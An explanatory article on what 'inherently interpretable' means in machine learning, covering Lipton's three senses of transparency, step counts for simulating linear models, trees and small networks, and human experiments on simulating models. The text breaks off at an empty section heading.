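# What "inherently interpretable" means: simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency

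## The models called interpretable and the three senses of the word

In machine learning, a program uses examples to work out a rule for making predictions. The resulting model is a function that takes a description of a case, such as a patient or a loan applicant, and returns a prediction. The items in the description, such as age or blood pressure, are the model's features, and the quantity to predict is the label. During training, a program adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until its predictions for cases with known labels are as close to those labels as it can get them. The parameters then stay fixed when people apply the model to cases whose labels they do not know.

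Researchers call some models inherently interpretable, meaning that a person is supposed to be able to understand them without a separate explanation. The usual examples are short linear formulas and small decision trees, as opposed to large neural networks, which are commonly called black boxes. But the term has no single agreed meaning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found at least three in use, and a model can meet one of them while failing another.

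### The models

Linear regression is the simplest of the models in question. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the features:

prediction = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

Here the x's are the feature values, the w's are the weights (also called coefficients) and b is a constant. In Google's beginner lesson *Linear regression*, a model with one feature predicts a car's miles per gallon as 34 − 4.6 × its weight in thousands of pounds. For a 4,000-pound car, it predicts 34 − 18.4 = 15.6 miles per gallon. Training usually means finding the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Adding engine displacement, acceleration, number of cylinders and horsepower as features gives the model five weights, and a prediction then takes five multiplications and five additions.

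Logistic regression is used for yes-or-no questions. It computes the same weighted sum, s, and passes it through the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 becomes 0.5, and a sum of −2 becomes about 0.12. A diabetes model of this kind would use sugar intake, body mass index and exercise to calculate the probability of having the disease. Lenders rely on such models too. Lipton cites a technical report in which FICO, the American credit-scoring company, gives interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression.

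The lasso trains a linear model differently, by minimising the squared errors plus a penalty, λ(|w₁| + … + |wₚ|), where the modeller chooses λ. If a feature contributes little, the penalty drives its weight to exactly zero, which removes the feature from the formula. Of the five features in the car model, the lasso might keep only the car's weight and horsepower. The result is a sparse linear model, in which most weights are zero. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a short history of the field by Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), describes the lasso as a way to reduce the number of parts that a person has to interpret.

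A generalized additive model, or GAM, keeps the sum but replaces each product wⱼxⱼ with a curve fⱼ(xⱼ). In the textbook chapter *GLM, GAM and more*, the statistician Christoph Molnar gives the example of bike rentals, which rise with the temperature, level off and then fall when the day gets too hot, a pattern that a straight line cannot fit. At 0 °C his fitted curve is 3,000 rentals below the average prediction. A single number can no longer summarize the effect of temperature, so a reader has to look at a plot. Because the curves are added together, the effect of one feature cannot depend on another unless the modeller adds a term for their interaction. In a linear version of the bike model with such a term, each extra degree adds 74.5 rentals on a day off but only 40.1 on a workday.

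Decision trees work quite differently. A tree is a branching sequence of questions, each of which compares one feature with a threshold, and every path ends in a prediction. A two-question tree might run: is diastolic blood pressure over 150, and if so, is the patient over 60? If both answers are yes, predict high risk. Huynh, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees*, set out the standard way of building one. Starting with all the training cases, the program searches for the feature and threshold whose split gives the lowest score

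(n_L/n) · Q(left group) + (n_R/n) · Q(right group)

where Q measures how mixed the labels in a group are, and n_L and n_R are the numbers of cases, out of n, that go left and right. It then repeats the search inside each group until it reaches a stopping rule, such as a maximum depth. The procedure is greedy: it takes the best split available at each step and does not look ahead. Close relatives of trees are rule-based systems, which consist of statements such as "if the patient is over 60 and smokes, predict 0.6".

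A neural network consists of units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function and passes the result on. In Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, one neuron has the inputs 2, −1 and 3 and the weights −1.3, 0.6 and 0.4. The sum is −2.0, and the logistic function turns it into about 0.12. Logistic regression uses the same arithmetic, so a single neuron of this type is no harder to follow than the credit model above. Networks become harder to follow as neurons are stacked. A network with two features, a layer of three neurons, a layer of two and one output has only 14 weights and six constants, and a patient person with a calculator could work through it, but in large networks one prediction can take millions of multiplications.

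### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

When a network is that large, people often give up on following its calculation. They leave the trained model unchanged and use a second method to explain its behaviour, which is called post-hoc explanation. Permutation feature importance, for example, shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much the model's error grows. A saliency map marks the pixels of an image that would change the output most if altered. LIME fits a small linear model to the large model's predictions near a single case.

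Transparency, by contrast, is an understanding of how the model itself works. Lipton separates two questions, "how does the model work?" and "what else can the model tell me?" The distinction matters because an answer to the second question can misdescribe how the model works. He points out that changing one pixel can greatly change a saliency map. He also describes a game-playing system in which a second model learned to imitate human players' commentary, so its explanations could sound plausible without describing how the first model chose its moves. Huynh and colleagues add that different post-hoc methods can give conflicting accounts of the same prediction. The car formula avoids this problem because the number 4.6 that a person reads is the same number used to compute the prediction. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines intrinsic interpretability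 by this property, that the explanation is inseparable from the computation.

Post-hoc explanations can still be useful. Lipton notes that they are the only kind people give of their own decisions, as nobody can inspect the workings of a doctor's brain. The border between post-hoc explanation and transparency is also not sharp. In *Methods Overview*, another chapter of his textbook (2025), Molnar shows that in a linear model the Shapley value, a familiar post-hoc quantity, is just the feature value times its weight, minus the average of that product over the data. The cars in Google's data weigh about 3,600 pounds on average, so for the 4,000-pound car the Shapley value of weight is roughly −1.8 miles per gallon. Someone who reports that figure is using a post-hoc method and reading a transparent model at the same time. Models are called inherently interpretable when their transparency is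 supposed to be enough without post-hoc explanation, and the dispute is over what transparency consists of.

### Where the three senses come from

In April 2015 Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of California, San Diego, published *The Myth of Model Interpretability* on the website KDnuggets. In it he disputed the popular claim that logistic regression is interpretable and neural networks are not. To see how common the claim was, he searched the web and got 2,410,000 results for "neural network black box" and 600,000 for "logistic regression black box". Most of the latter mentioned logistic regression only as the interpretable alternative.

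Lipton's doubts were about scale. He gave the example of a logistic regression for diabetes with a million features, where the evidence for a prediction is spread thinly over all of them. A sentence naming the three largest contributions would be easy to write but would misdescribe the model. Linear models also often need heavily processed inputs to match the accuracy of neural networks, so avoiding an unintelligible network with simple features may mean accepting unintelligible features in a simple model. The post already separated understanding a model from understanding the algorithm that produced it. Lipton thought the algorithms for linear models were clearly easier to understand, but in his experience people who ask for interpretability seldom mean understanding the algorithm.

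Lipton developed the argument into the 2016 paper, written for a workshop on human interpretability in machine learning. He started from the observation that "many authors proclaim their models to be interpretable axiomatically", as he wrote in the later version in *Communications of the ACM* (2018). Either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims made with it only looked scientific. After reading the papers, Lipton took the second view.

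The motives he found were just as mixed. Some researchers wanted trust in a model, while others wanted clues about causes or a check on fairness. He argued that accuracy on test data captures none of these aims. His example is a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might have withdrawn the treatment that kept their risk low, and test accuracy would not have revealed this danger.

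Lipton then divided transparency according to what a person understands: the whole model, its parts or its training algorithm.

- **Simulatability** concerns the whole model: a person can take an input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation to the prediction.
- **Decomposability** concerns the parts: each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can state.
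- **Algorithmic transparency** concerns the training procedure: people understand it well enough to prove, for example, that it converges to a unique solution.

From this he drew the provocative conclusion that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable". People can disagree about how much time is reasonable, but human capacity is limited, so the disagreement covers only a few orders of magnitude. The size of a linear model or a tree has no such limit. A linear model with a million nonzero weights needs a million multiplications for one prediction, while the small network described above needs 14, so the network is more interpretable if the test is whether a person can follow the calculation.

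Lipton's argument about size shows only that belonging to a particular family does not guarantee that a model is simulatable. He accepts that linear models have an advantage over neural networks in algorithmic transparency, and his objection to their decomposability mainly concerns processed inputs, which a modeller can sometimes avoid. He asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to first choose a definition and then show that the model meets it. His conclusion has to be tested separately for each sense, on actual formulas and trees and, for simulatability, with people trying to use them.

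### How authors use the label now

Ten years after Lipton's paper, the three terms are standard vocabulary, but the habit he criticised persists. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and gave each type of model one of his three terms as its primary label. It assigned decomposability to linear regression, logistic regression, the lasso and GAMs, and simulatability to decision trees and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. It assigned algorithmic transparency to naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent, and to nearest-neighbour methods, which predict from the most similar stored cases.

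The labels fit Lipton's definitions loosely. His standard example of simulatability was the sparse formulas that the lasso produces. Billa and colleagues take algorithmic transparency to mean that the path from input to output can be inspected, whereas Lipton meant that people understand the training process. They do recognise that a model's type guarantees little about its interpretability, since they limited their ordinary decision trees to a depth of six to keep them simulatable.

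Huynh and colleagues write that decision trees satisfy simulatability and decomposability, without setting a limit on their size. Yet in the same paper they develop a new method because ordinary trees grow too deep to interpret on DNA sequences, where each question can cover only one position.

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) make a more explicit case for rating model families in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. They hold that interpretability is "primarily a feature of the form of the model", and argue that Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant had another value. On that basis they rank types of model from deep networks ("barely interpretable") up to formulas with a handful of parameters, though they warn that the ranking is subjective. They also allow an exception for special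 values such as zero, which can make a model simpler. This exception is large for linear models, because the lasso is designed to set weights to zero, and two linear models of the same form can differ by thousands of nonzero weights.

Sources that rate whole families of models disagree with one another. A decision forest combines the predictions of many trees, often hundreds. Google's glossary describes decision forests as "highly interpretable", while Gambhir and colleagues put ensembles of trees under "somewhat interpretable". Molnar contrasts the random forest, the best-known kind, with inherently interpretable models. None of these sources ties its rating to one of the three senses, so it is hard to tell whether they disagree about forests or about what "interpretable" means.

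Molnar is also stricter about linear models and decision trees. In 2020, he and his colleagues wrote that deep trees, and linear models with hundreds of features and complex interactions, are no longer very interpretable. In the 2025 chapter, he would call only very sparse linear models and very short trees "entirely interpretable", if any models at all, and he doesn't specify how sparse or how short they must be.

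## Simulatability: working the whole model through

Lipton's definition of simulatability contains two requirements that are easily mistaken for one. A person must be able to step through the calculations for a prediction in reasonable time and, in what Lipton calls the strictest sense of transparency, "contemplate the entire model at once". Contemplating the model means holding all of it in mind, ready for any case, whereas stepping through a prediction involves only the calculations for one case. A person can do those line by line, writing down each result and then forgetting the line that produced it.

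A decision tree can contain many more questions than a single prediction uses, because each case follows only one path through the tree. Lipton therefore suggested that simulatability might have two subtypes. One is based on the model's total size, which is the number of weights, questions or rules a person would have to take in. The other is based on the operation count, which is the number of elementary steps needed to compute one prediction. The distinction hardly matters for a linear model, because every nonzero weight enters every prediction. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of surveys, lists the same two measures.

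A model can also have few parameters but take a long time to work through. A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as hourly measurements from a patient, and applies the same weights at every time step. The smallest version keeps one running value. To update it, the network multiplies the new measurement by one weight and the old running value by another, adds the two products and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function. This rule has three parameters, but working through 50 measurements takes 100 multiplications, 100 additions and 50 evaluations of the nonlinear function.

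Anyone who wants to make models more simulatable therefore has to decide which quantity to reduce. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks that a small decision tree could imitate, and they needed a measure of the tree's complexity that training could reduce. They chose the average path length, the mean number of questions that a case has to pass, because simulation, as Lipton describes it, means stepping through the calculations for a prediction. They argued that counting all the nodes might penalise accurate trees that settle most cases quickly and need longer logic only for a few outliers. But the average can be low even when those outliers take many steps. If nine patients in ten reach a prediction after two questions and the tenth after twelve, the average is three, although a doctor would have to work through all twelve for the tenth patient.

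### Counting the steps

The table counts each multiplication, addition, comparison or reading from a plot as one step. A network's hidden units are the neurons between its inputs and its output. Each hidden unit here replaces a negative sum with zero, which takes one comparison.

| Model | What there is to take in | Steps for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model with k nonzero weights | k weights and a constant | k multiplications, k additions |
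| GAM with p curves | p curves and a constant | p readings from a plot, p additions |
| Decision tree | every question and every prediction | one comparison per question on the path |
| List of r if-then rules | r rules | at most r rules to check |
| Network with p inputs, h hidden units in one layer and one output | h(p + 1) weights and h + 1 constants | h(p + 1) multiplications, h(p + 1) additions, h comparisons |

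Some real models are small enough for a person to work through easily. *Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a rule list for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The list, which a program derived from the records of 12,586 patients, predicts the risk of a stroke within a year using only seven if-then statements.

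One prediction takes 39 steps in a small network with 5 inputs, 3 hidden units and 1 output. Each hidden unit needs five multiplications, five additions (including one for the constant) and one comparison. The output needs three multiplications and three additions. The total is 18 multiplications, 18 additions and 3 comparisons.

These are the steps a person would take with a pencil, and a computer's count is higher. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, logged the arithmetic and true-or-false operations a program performed while running a model. On one of their decision trees, an input that went through five questions took 17 operations, and one that went through ten took 32. That is three operations per question plus two at the end, because the program also fetches a value from memory and checks whether the path has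 ended. A person with the tree on paper would count five and ten steps, so two counts are comparable only if they include the same kinds of steps.

### A compact network against a large linear model

By operation count, Lipton is right that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a large linear model. A linear model with 5,000 nonzero weights takes 10,000 steps, about 256 times as many as the 39-step network. Even a linear model with 20 nonzero weights takes 40 steps, one more than the network.

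Two surveys support Lipton's claim with an easier case. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, do not count rule systems with too many rules as simulatable, but they do count a network made of a single perceptron, the simplest kind of neuron. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) allows that a network with no hidden layers could be simulatable. With one output, such a network does essentially the same arithmetic as logistic regression, so it tells us little about networks in general. The 39-step network has a hidden layer and is still small enough to work through.

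The comparison with 5,000 weights is a little unfair because the two models do not use the same features. A linear model would take ten steps on the network's five features, while a network with three hidden units would take 15,003 multiplications on the linear model's 5,000 features. If both models use every feature as it stands, the linear model always needs fewer steps.

Given the same features, the network can take fewer steps than the linear model only when the linear model needs extra terms to be accurate enough. Suppose the true relationship is curved, and the modeller adds every square and every product of two features. The linear model then has 20 terms: the five original features, five squares and ten products. Computing the new terms takes 15 multiplications, and the weighted sum takes 20 multiplications and 20 additions, for a total of 55 steps compared with the network's 39.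 The lasso may then remove some of the terms. Billa and colleagues, who tested this kind of polynomial regression, write that it gains accuracy but loses transparency because the number of terms explodes.

The network also looks worse if the test is whether a person can contemplate the whole model at once. Each of its three hidden units is either at zero or active, which allows up to eight combinations, and each combination gives a different linear formula for the prediction. To tell how increasing a feature by one changes the prediction, a person has to know which formula applies, whereas in a plain linear model the change is always the feature's weight. Eight formulas with five weights each are still far easier to survey than one formula with 5,000, but the 20-weight model is probably easier to hold in mind than the network, even though it takes slightly more operations to work through.

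### What "reasonable" leaves open

Even if people disagree by only a few orders of magnitude about what time is "reasonable", that can change which models count as simulatable. Suppose a person with a calculator needs ten seconds per step, including the time to write the result down. They can then do 6 steps in a minute, 360 in an hour and 2,880 in an eight-hour day. A linear model takes about two steps per nonzero weight, a multiplication and an addition, so the limits are 3, 180 and 1,440 nonzero weights. A model with a million weights exceeds all three limits, but one with 50 can be worked through in an hour and one with 500 in a day.

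A person may make a mistake before running out of time. Someone who gets one step in a hundred wrong will complete 39 steps without a mistake about two times in three, and the 360 steps of an hour's work less than 3% of the time. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin and colleagues (2020) therefore interpret simulatability as reproducing the output within a reasonable error margin as well as a reasonable time. They note that no specific protocol exists for measuring it. An earlier study they cite measured how far people's estimates were from a linear model's output, while Virgolin and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. A person can do well on either test with a good rough estimate, without doing every calculation as Lipton required.

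The reasonable amount of time depends on the person's task. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, contrast bedside decisions, which need explanations that can be understood quickly, with scientific work or checks for discrimination, where users may be willing to spend hours. Slack and colleagues describe a defence attorney who wants to verify a client's risk score, and who might well spend an afternoon on a single prediction. The time limit can also change which explanation works best. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) tested this with simulated users who had to predict a model's output. Sparse explanations and faithful ones, which track the model closely, worked equally well without time pressure, but the sparse ones worked better under it.

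The definition also leaves open who the person is and what tools they may use. Murdoch and colleagues specify the human "for whom the interpretation is intended" and require that this human simulate the model internally, which seems to rule out pencil and paper. They call this a very strong constraint, which models can generally meet only when there are few features and the underlying relationship is simple. Slack and colleagues define simulatability as running the model independently of a computer, yet they let participants use Google's search bar as a calculator. Expertise also matters. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that experience determines how people group information into units, which they call cognitive chunks. A clinician may treat autism and ADHD as two examples of developmental disease, while a layperson has to remember them as two separate facts.

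A few authors have nevertheless named numbers. The strictest are in Honegger's (2018) master's thesis, *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, where he says a person of normal cognition can simulate a linear regression with at most two variables, or a decision tree of depth two with four end points. He bases these limits on short-term memory and did not test them experimentally. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses a higher figure. She argues that sparsity is often a useful measure of interpretability because people can handle at most 7 ± 2 "cognitive entities" at once.

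The gap between two and seven may reflect different ways of counting entities. A prediction from Honegger's two-variable regression already involves seven items: two feature values, two weights, a constant and two products. In any case, a memory limit mainly affects whether a person can contemplate the whole model. It matters much less for stepping through a prediction, because the person can write down the intermediate results.

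Limiting the number of operations also has problems. Wu and colleagues say that networks with a few dozen units can have far too many parameters to step through easily. A network with 5 inputs and 36 hidden units takes 468 steps, the same as a linear model with 234 nonzero weights, so anyone who accepts their judgement should also reject linear models of that size. Slack and colleagues tentatively suggest a limit of about 100 operations, based on their experiment, but only the neural networks in their study were that large, so they could not tell whether size or model type was to blame. Under their way of counting, a path of 32 questions takes 98 operations, so a limit on operations alone would admit a tree in which every path is that long. Such a tree would have more than four billion end points, too many for anyone to contemplate.

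### The clerk who follows the formula

Even with an agreed time limit, it is doubtful that working a model through amounts to understanding it. The argument against goes like this:

1. A model is simulatable for a person who can step through all of its calculations in reasonable time.
2. A clerk who can multiply and add can do this with any short formula.
3. The clerk may have no idea what the features stand for, or how the prediction would respond if they changed.
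4. Transparency is an understanding of how the model works, and a person who knows neither of these things does not have it.

If the premises hold, simulatability is not sufficient for transparency.

Slack and colleagues gave participants a logistic regression as a worksheet. They used artificial datasets and labelled the features with letters so that nobody could draw on knowledge of the subject. Participants had to multiply each value by its weight, add up the products, add 0.02, compute 1 divided by (1 + 2.7 to the power of minus the total), and mark "Yes" if the result was greater than 0.5. Someone who understood the formula could skip the last calculation, because the result exceeds 0.5 exactly when the total is positive. Someone following the steps without understanding them would type the expression into the search bar and get the same answer.

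Lipton can reply that he made stepping through a model necessary for fully understanding it, not sufficient. He also pairs it with contemplating the whole model, which the clerk does not do. Murdoch and colleagues guard against the clerk explicitly by requiring a person to both simulate and "reason about" the model's decision process. The objection is stronger against authors who treat successful simulation as proof of understanding. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) calls a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and says this ability indicates that the person understands why the model produces its outputs.

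The third premise also conflates two kinds of ignorance. If the clerk doesn't know that feature *a* is blood pressure, the problem is a lack of decomposability, which Lipton treats as a separate sense of transparency, so a defender of simulatability can set it aside. Not knowing how the prediction responds to a change is harder to set aside, because it is ignorance of the formula itself, whatever its letters stand for. A test can also detect it.

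### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two such tests. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation, which may be the model itself, and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the output and must say what would have to change for the model to produce a different, desired output. Hase and Bansal altered the counterfactual task because asking people to invent changes is hard on a large scale. In their version, the researchers change the input and the person predicts the new output.

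The car formula from Google's lesson predicts miles per gallon as 34 − 4.6 × weight in thousands of pounds. In forward simulation, a person works out the prediction for a 4,000-pound car, which is 15.6. In Hase and Bansal's version of counterfactual simulation, the person works out what the model would predict if the car weighed 3,000 pounds instead. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, the person works out how light the car must be for a prediction of 20, which is about 3,040 pounds.

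The reply to the clerk objection is that answering counterfactual questions takes more than executing the formula. A person who understands the formula knows that removing 1,000 pounds adds 4.6 miles per gallon, and can go from 15.6 to 20.2 without starting again. But a clerk with enough time can also answer Hase and Bansal's question, by rerunning the formula with the new weight, so their version separates the two people only if something prevents the rerun. Doshi-Velez and Kim's version is harder for the clerk because no single run gives the answer, although the clerk could eventually find it by trial and error.

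Slack and colleagues made rerunning difficult. In their "what if" task, participants saw their completed worksheet and a slightly changed input, but the sheet had no blanks for a new calculation. One example worksheet shows a network with two inputs and two layers of three hidden units. For *a* = −85 and *b* = −17, all three units in the second layer are at zero, so the answer, "No", depends only on the constant at the end. The new question changes *a* to −89, which raises two units in the first layer and leaves the third at zero. The two that rise have only negative or zero weights into the second layer, so that layer stays at zero and the answer remains "No". Someone who can reason this way understands something about the network that someone who only does the arithmetic does not. Participants could also have repeated the old answer without thinking, so the researchers chose inputs that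 changed the correct answer half the time.

The "what if" task therefore answers part of the objection, because success in it is better evidence of understanding than success in forward simulation, provided that recalculation is impractical and guessing is unlikely to succeed. It also makes the senses of transparency harder to separate. Virgolin and colleagues asked people how a formula behaves when one variable moves within an interval, which is very close to a counterfactual question, but they used the answers to measure decomposability.

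Hase and Bansal's tests also shift the meaning of simulatability. Their participants study examples of a neural network's predictions, with and without post-hoc explanations, and then predict what the network will do on other inputs. A person could do well at this by knowing the subject, because an accurate model usually gives the true answer. Hase and Bansal therefore balanced the test cases between those the model got right and those it got wrong. These tests are a sensible way to find out whether an explanation is useful, but a high score would not make the network simulatable in Lipton's sense, because the participants never step through its calculations.

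Unlike a complete formula, which fixes an output for every input, an explanation in words may not settle the model's answer. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested language models' explanations of their own answers by counterfactual simulation, in which people use an explanation to infer the model's answer to a changed question. Their annotators disagreed about whether one explanation implied an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", so they asked annotators whether the explanation logically entails an output for the changed question. They measured precision only on the questions where it does, as the share in which the inferred answer matches the model's actual output.

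More recently, researchers have begun to use language models in place of the human predictors. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can get the right answer without using the explanations they receive, whereas the clerk gets it by following the formula without understanding it.

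## Whether people can simulate the models

Counting the steps in a calculation does not show whether people can complete it. Since 2018, several groups of researchers have given people a model and a case, then compared their answers with the model's output. Most of this work is five to eight years old, but it includes experiments with hundreds or thousands of participants, and two studies from 2026 fill some of its gaps.

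### Trees, logistic regression and small networks

In 2019, Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who solved a simple addition problem and said they had really tried. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. The artificial datasets had two, three or five features and were simple enough for every model to classify all the test cases correctly. Participants saw the tree as a diagram and the other two models as worksheets. They worked out the output for one case, then answered the "what if" question about a slightly changed version of it.

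| Model | First case correct | Changed case correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |
| Expected from guessing | 465 (50%) | 465 (50%) | about 233 (25%) |

People did best with the trees. On the first case, the gap between logistic regression and the networks was small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment gives no good evidence that a logistic regression is easier to simulate than a small network. People did take noticeably longer with the networks, in some cases more than 30 minutes. On the changed case, they did clearly better with logistic regression than with the networks, where they did no better than guessing.

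These percentages overstate how many people could simulate each model, because half of all guesses are right. If each person either worked out the answer or guessed, the 64% score for logistic regression means that about 27% worked it out and half of the rest guessed correctly. The same calculation gives 54% for the trees and 20% for the networks. This correction is rough, because a person can make a small arithmetic mistake and still end up on the right side of the threshold. But it suggests that most participants did not manage to work through a logistic regression with at most five features, even with a worksheet that spelled out every step.

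The trees also had an advantage on the changed case, because people could follow the new path on the diagram, while the worksheets left no room for a second calculation. For trees, the second question was therefore much the same task as the first, which would explain why the two scores are almost identical. The trees' 77% on changed cases is thus weaker evidence of counterfactual understanding than the 62% for logistic regression.

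Slack and colleagues predicted that people would take longer and be less accurate as the operation count rose. People did take longer, but accuracy clearly fell only for the trees, with no obvious trend for the other two models. The researchers suggest that the range of counts for those two models was too narrow, or that some participants never understood the arithmetic task, which would hide any effect of the operation count.

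### Seeing the weights of a linear model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) kept a linear model's predictions the same and changed only what people saw of the model. In four experiments with 3,800 participants, people estimated New York City apartment prices with a model's help. Some used a two-feature model that added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others used an eight-feature model with the same weights for those two features. Within each group, half saw the weights and half saw only the prediction. The researchers chose typical apartments for which both models gave the same price when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so any difference in behaviour on these apartments had to come from the display.

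In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then went through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those with a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual one and then estimated the price themselves. The people who could see the two-feature model's weights guessed its predictions best. Those who saw eight weights did worse than people who saw no weights. A linear model with eight weights takes only 16 steps to calculate, which a person with a calculator could finish in under three minutes at ten seconds a step. But the display did not lead people through the calculation as Slack's worksheets did, and the size of their errors suggests that many estimated the predictions instead of calculating them.

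There is also some evidence that people can remember a model with two weights. In a pilot for a later experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two weights on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's predictions than other participants did. The researchers suspect that they had memorised the weights and were using them.

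Being able to simulate the model did not make people follow it more closely. Participants with the visible two-feature model stayed no closer to its predictions than participants with the hidden eight-feature model, although copying the model would have made them more accurate on average. In the first experiment they reported slightly more confidence in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant in the second.

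The most surprising result concerned an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 to the price for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they priced this apartment far too high. The visible weights showed exactly where the error came from, yet people who saw them corrected the price less than people who did not. A second experiment with 750 new participants and all prices a tenth as high gave the same result.

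The third and fourth experiments limit this finding. In the third, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard of any model, and visible weights no longer affected how well they corrected the error. In the fourth, 800 people used the two-feature model without first estimating the prices themselves, and the harm returned. But the effect of visible weights was too small to detect among the half of participants who saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers probably distracted people from the apartment's odd features. If so, a simple warning can prevent the harm. Still, visible weights did not help people correct the error in any of the four experiments.

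They did help the researchers, who knew from the large weight on bathrooms what kind of apartment the model would misprice. The researchers had time to study the formula and were looking for its weaknesses, while the participants were laypeople pricing one apartment after another. The experiments covered only one kind of model and one task. People with the two-feature model could see six facts about each apartment that it did not use, which may have made them trust it less.

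Linear models for text are much larger, because every word can be a feature. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi, Lipton and colleagues (2021) tested one that labels hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Participants guessed the model's label for each review, then edited the text to make the model less confident in it. During training rounds, one group saw the weights after each guess, shown as highlighting on the words. This group guessed correctly 54.5% of the time, against 53.1% for a group that saw no weights. Neither group could see the weights while guessing, so the experiment tested what people had learned from them, not whether they could add up the weights to get the label.

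Editing gave a different result. People who could see the weights lowered the model's confidence by an average of 21.3 percentage points, compared with 8.0 for those who couldn't. In test rounds, when the highlighting was removed, the first group lowered it by 8.9 points and the second by 5.9, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Arora and colleagues note that a person may learn how a few words affect the prediction without understanding how all the words combine.

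### What makes rules and formulas harder

A decision set is a collection of if-then rules, which people use by finding the rule that fits the case. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote such rules by hand and varied them in several ways. They told participants that the rules described aliens' food preferences or medical treatments, so that participants would not rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to use the rules to make a recommendation, check one, or say whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer.

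People took more time on longer and more complicated rules. Each extra line added about one second, and each new concept they had to work out along the way added about six. Repeating the same conditions in several rules had no clear effect on time. Accuracy changed little, and none of these effects on it were significant. The researchers had asked participants to put accuracy first and speed second, which they think is why harder rules slowed people down rather than causing more mistakes. They had also excluded people who failed the practice questions, which probably kept accuracy high. People did make more mistakes when they had to reason about a change than when they made a recommendation.

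The layout of the rules mattered too. People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept than when they used a name defined separately. Familiar categories help a clinician, but these participants had never seen the concepts before and had to look each one up. The logic was equally complex in both layouts, so a measure based only on the logic would not capture the difference.

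For mathematical formulas, the kind of operation seems to matter more than the number of operations. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin and colleagues report on an online survey with 334 responses. Each respondent answered four questions about simulatability, such as choosing the value of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) for x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28, which is about −41. Four more tested decomposability through the effect of changing one variable. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence and fitted a linear model to the result:

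score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings

Size is the number of variables, constants and operations in the formula. Non-arithmetic operations include sines and square roots, and a nesting is one such operation applied directly to another. Adding a constant to a formula lowers the score by 0.9 points, because it brings in one operation and two symbols. Taking the sine lowers it by 4.1 points, and taking the sine of an existing square root lowers it by 8.6. A plain operation count would be the same for all three changes, since each adds one operation.

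The exact weights are uncertain because the fit used only 73 data points and had an average error of 26%. A more serious limitation is that the researchers pooled the answers to both kinds of question, assuming that both measure interpretability equally well. The published analysis therefore cannot show whether the people who could calculate a formula's output also understood how the formula responds to a change, which the objection about the clerk puts in doubt.

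### Trees against weights in 2026

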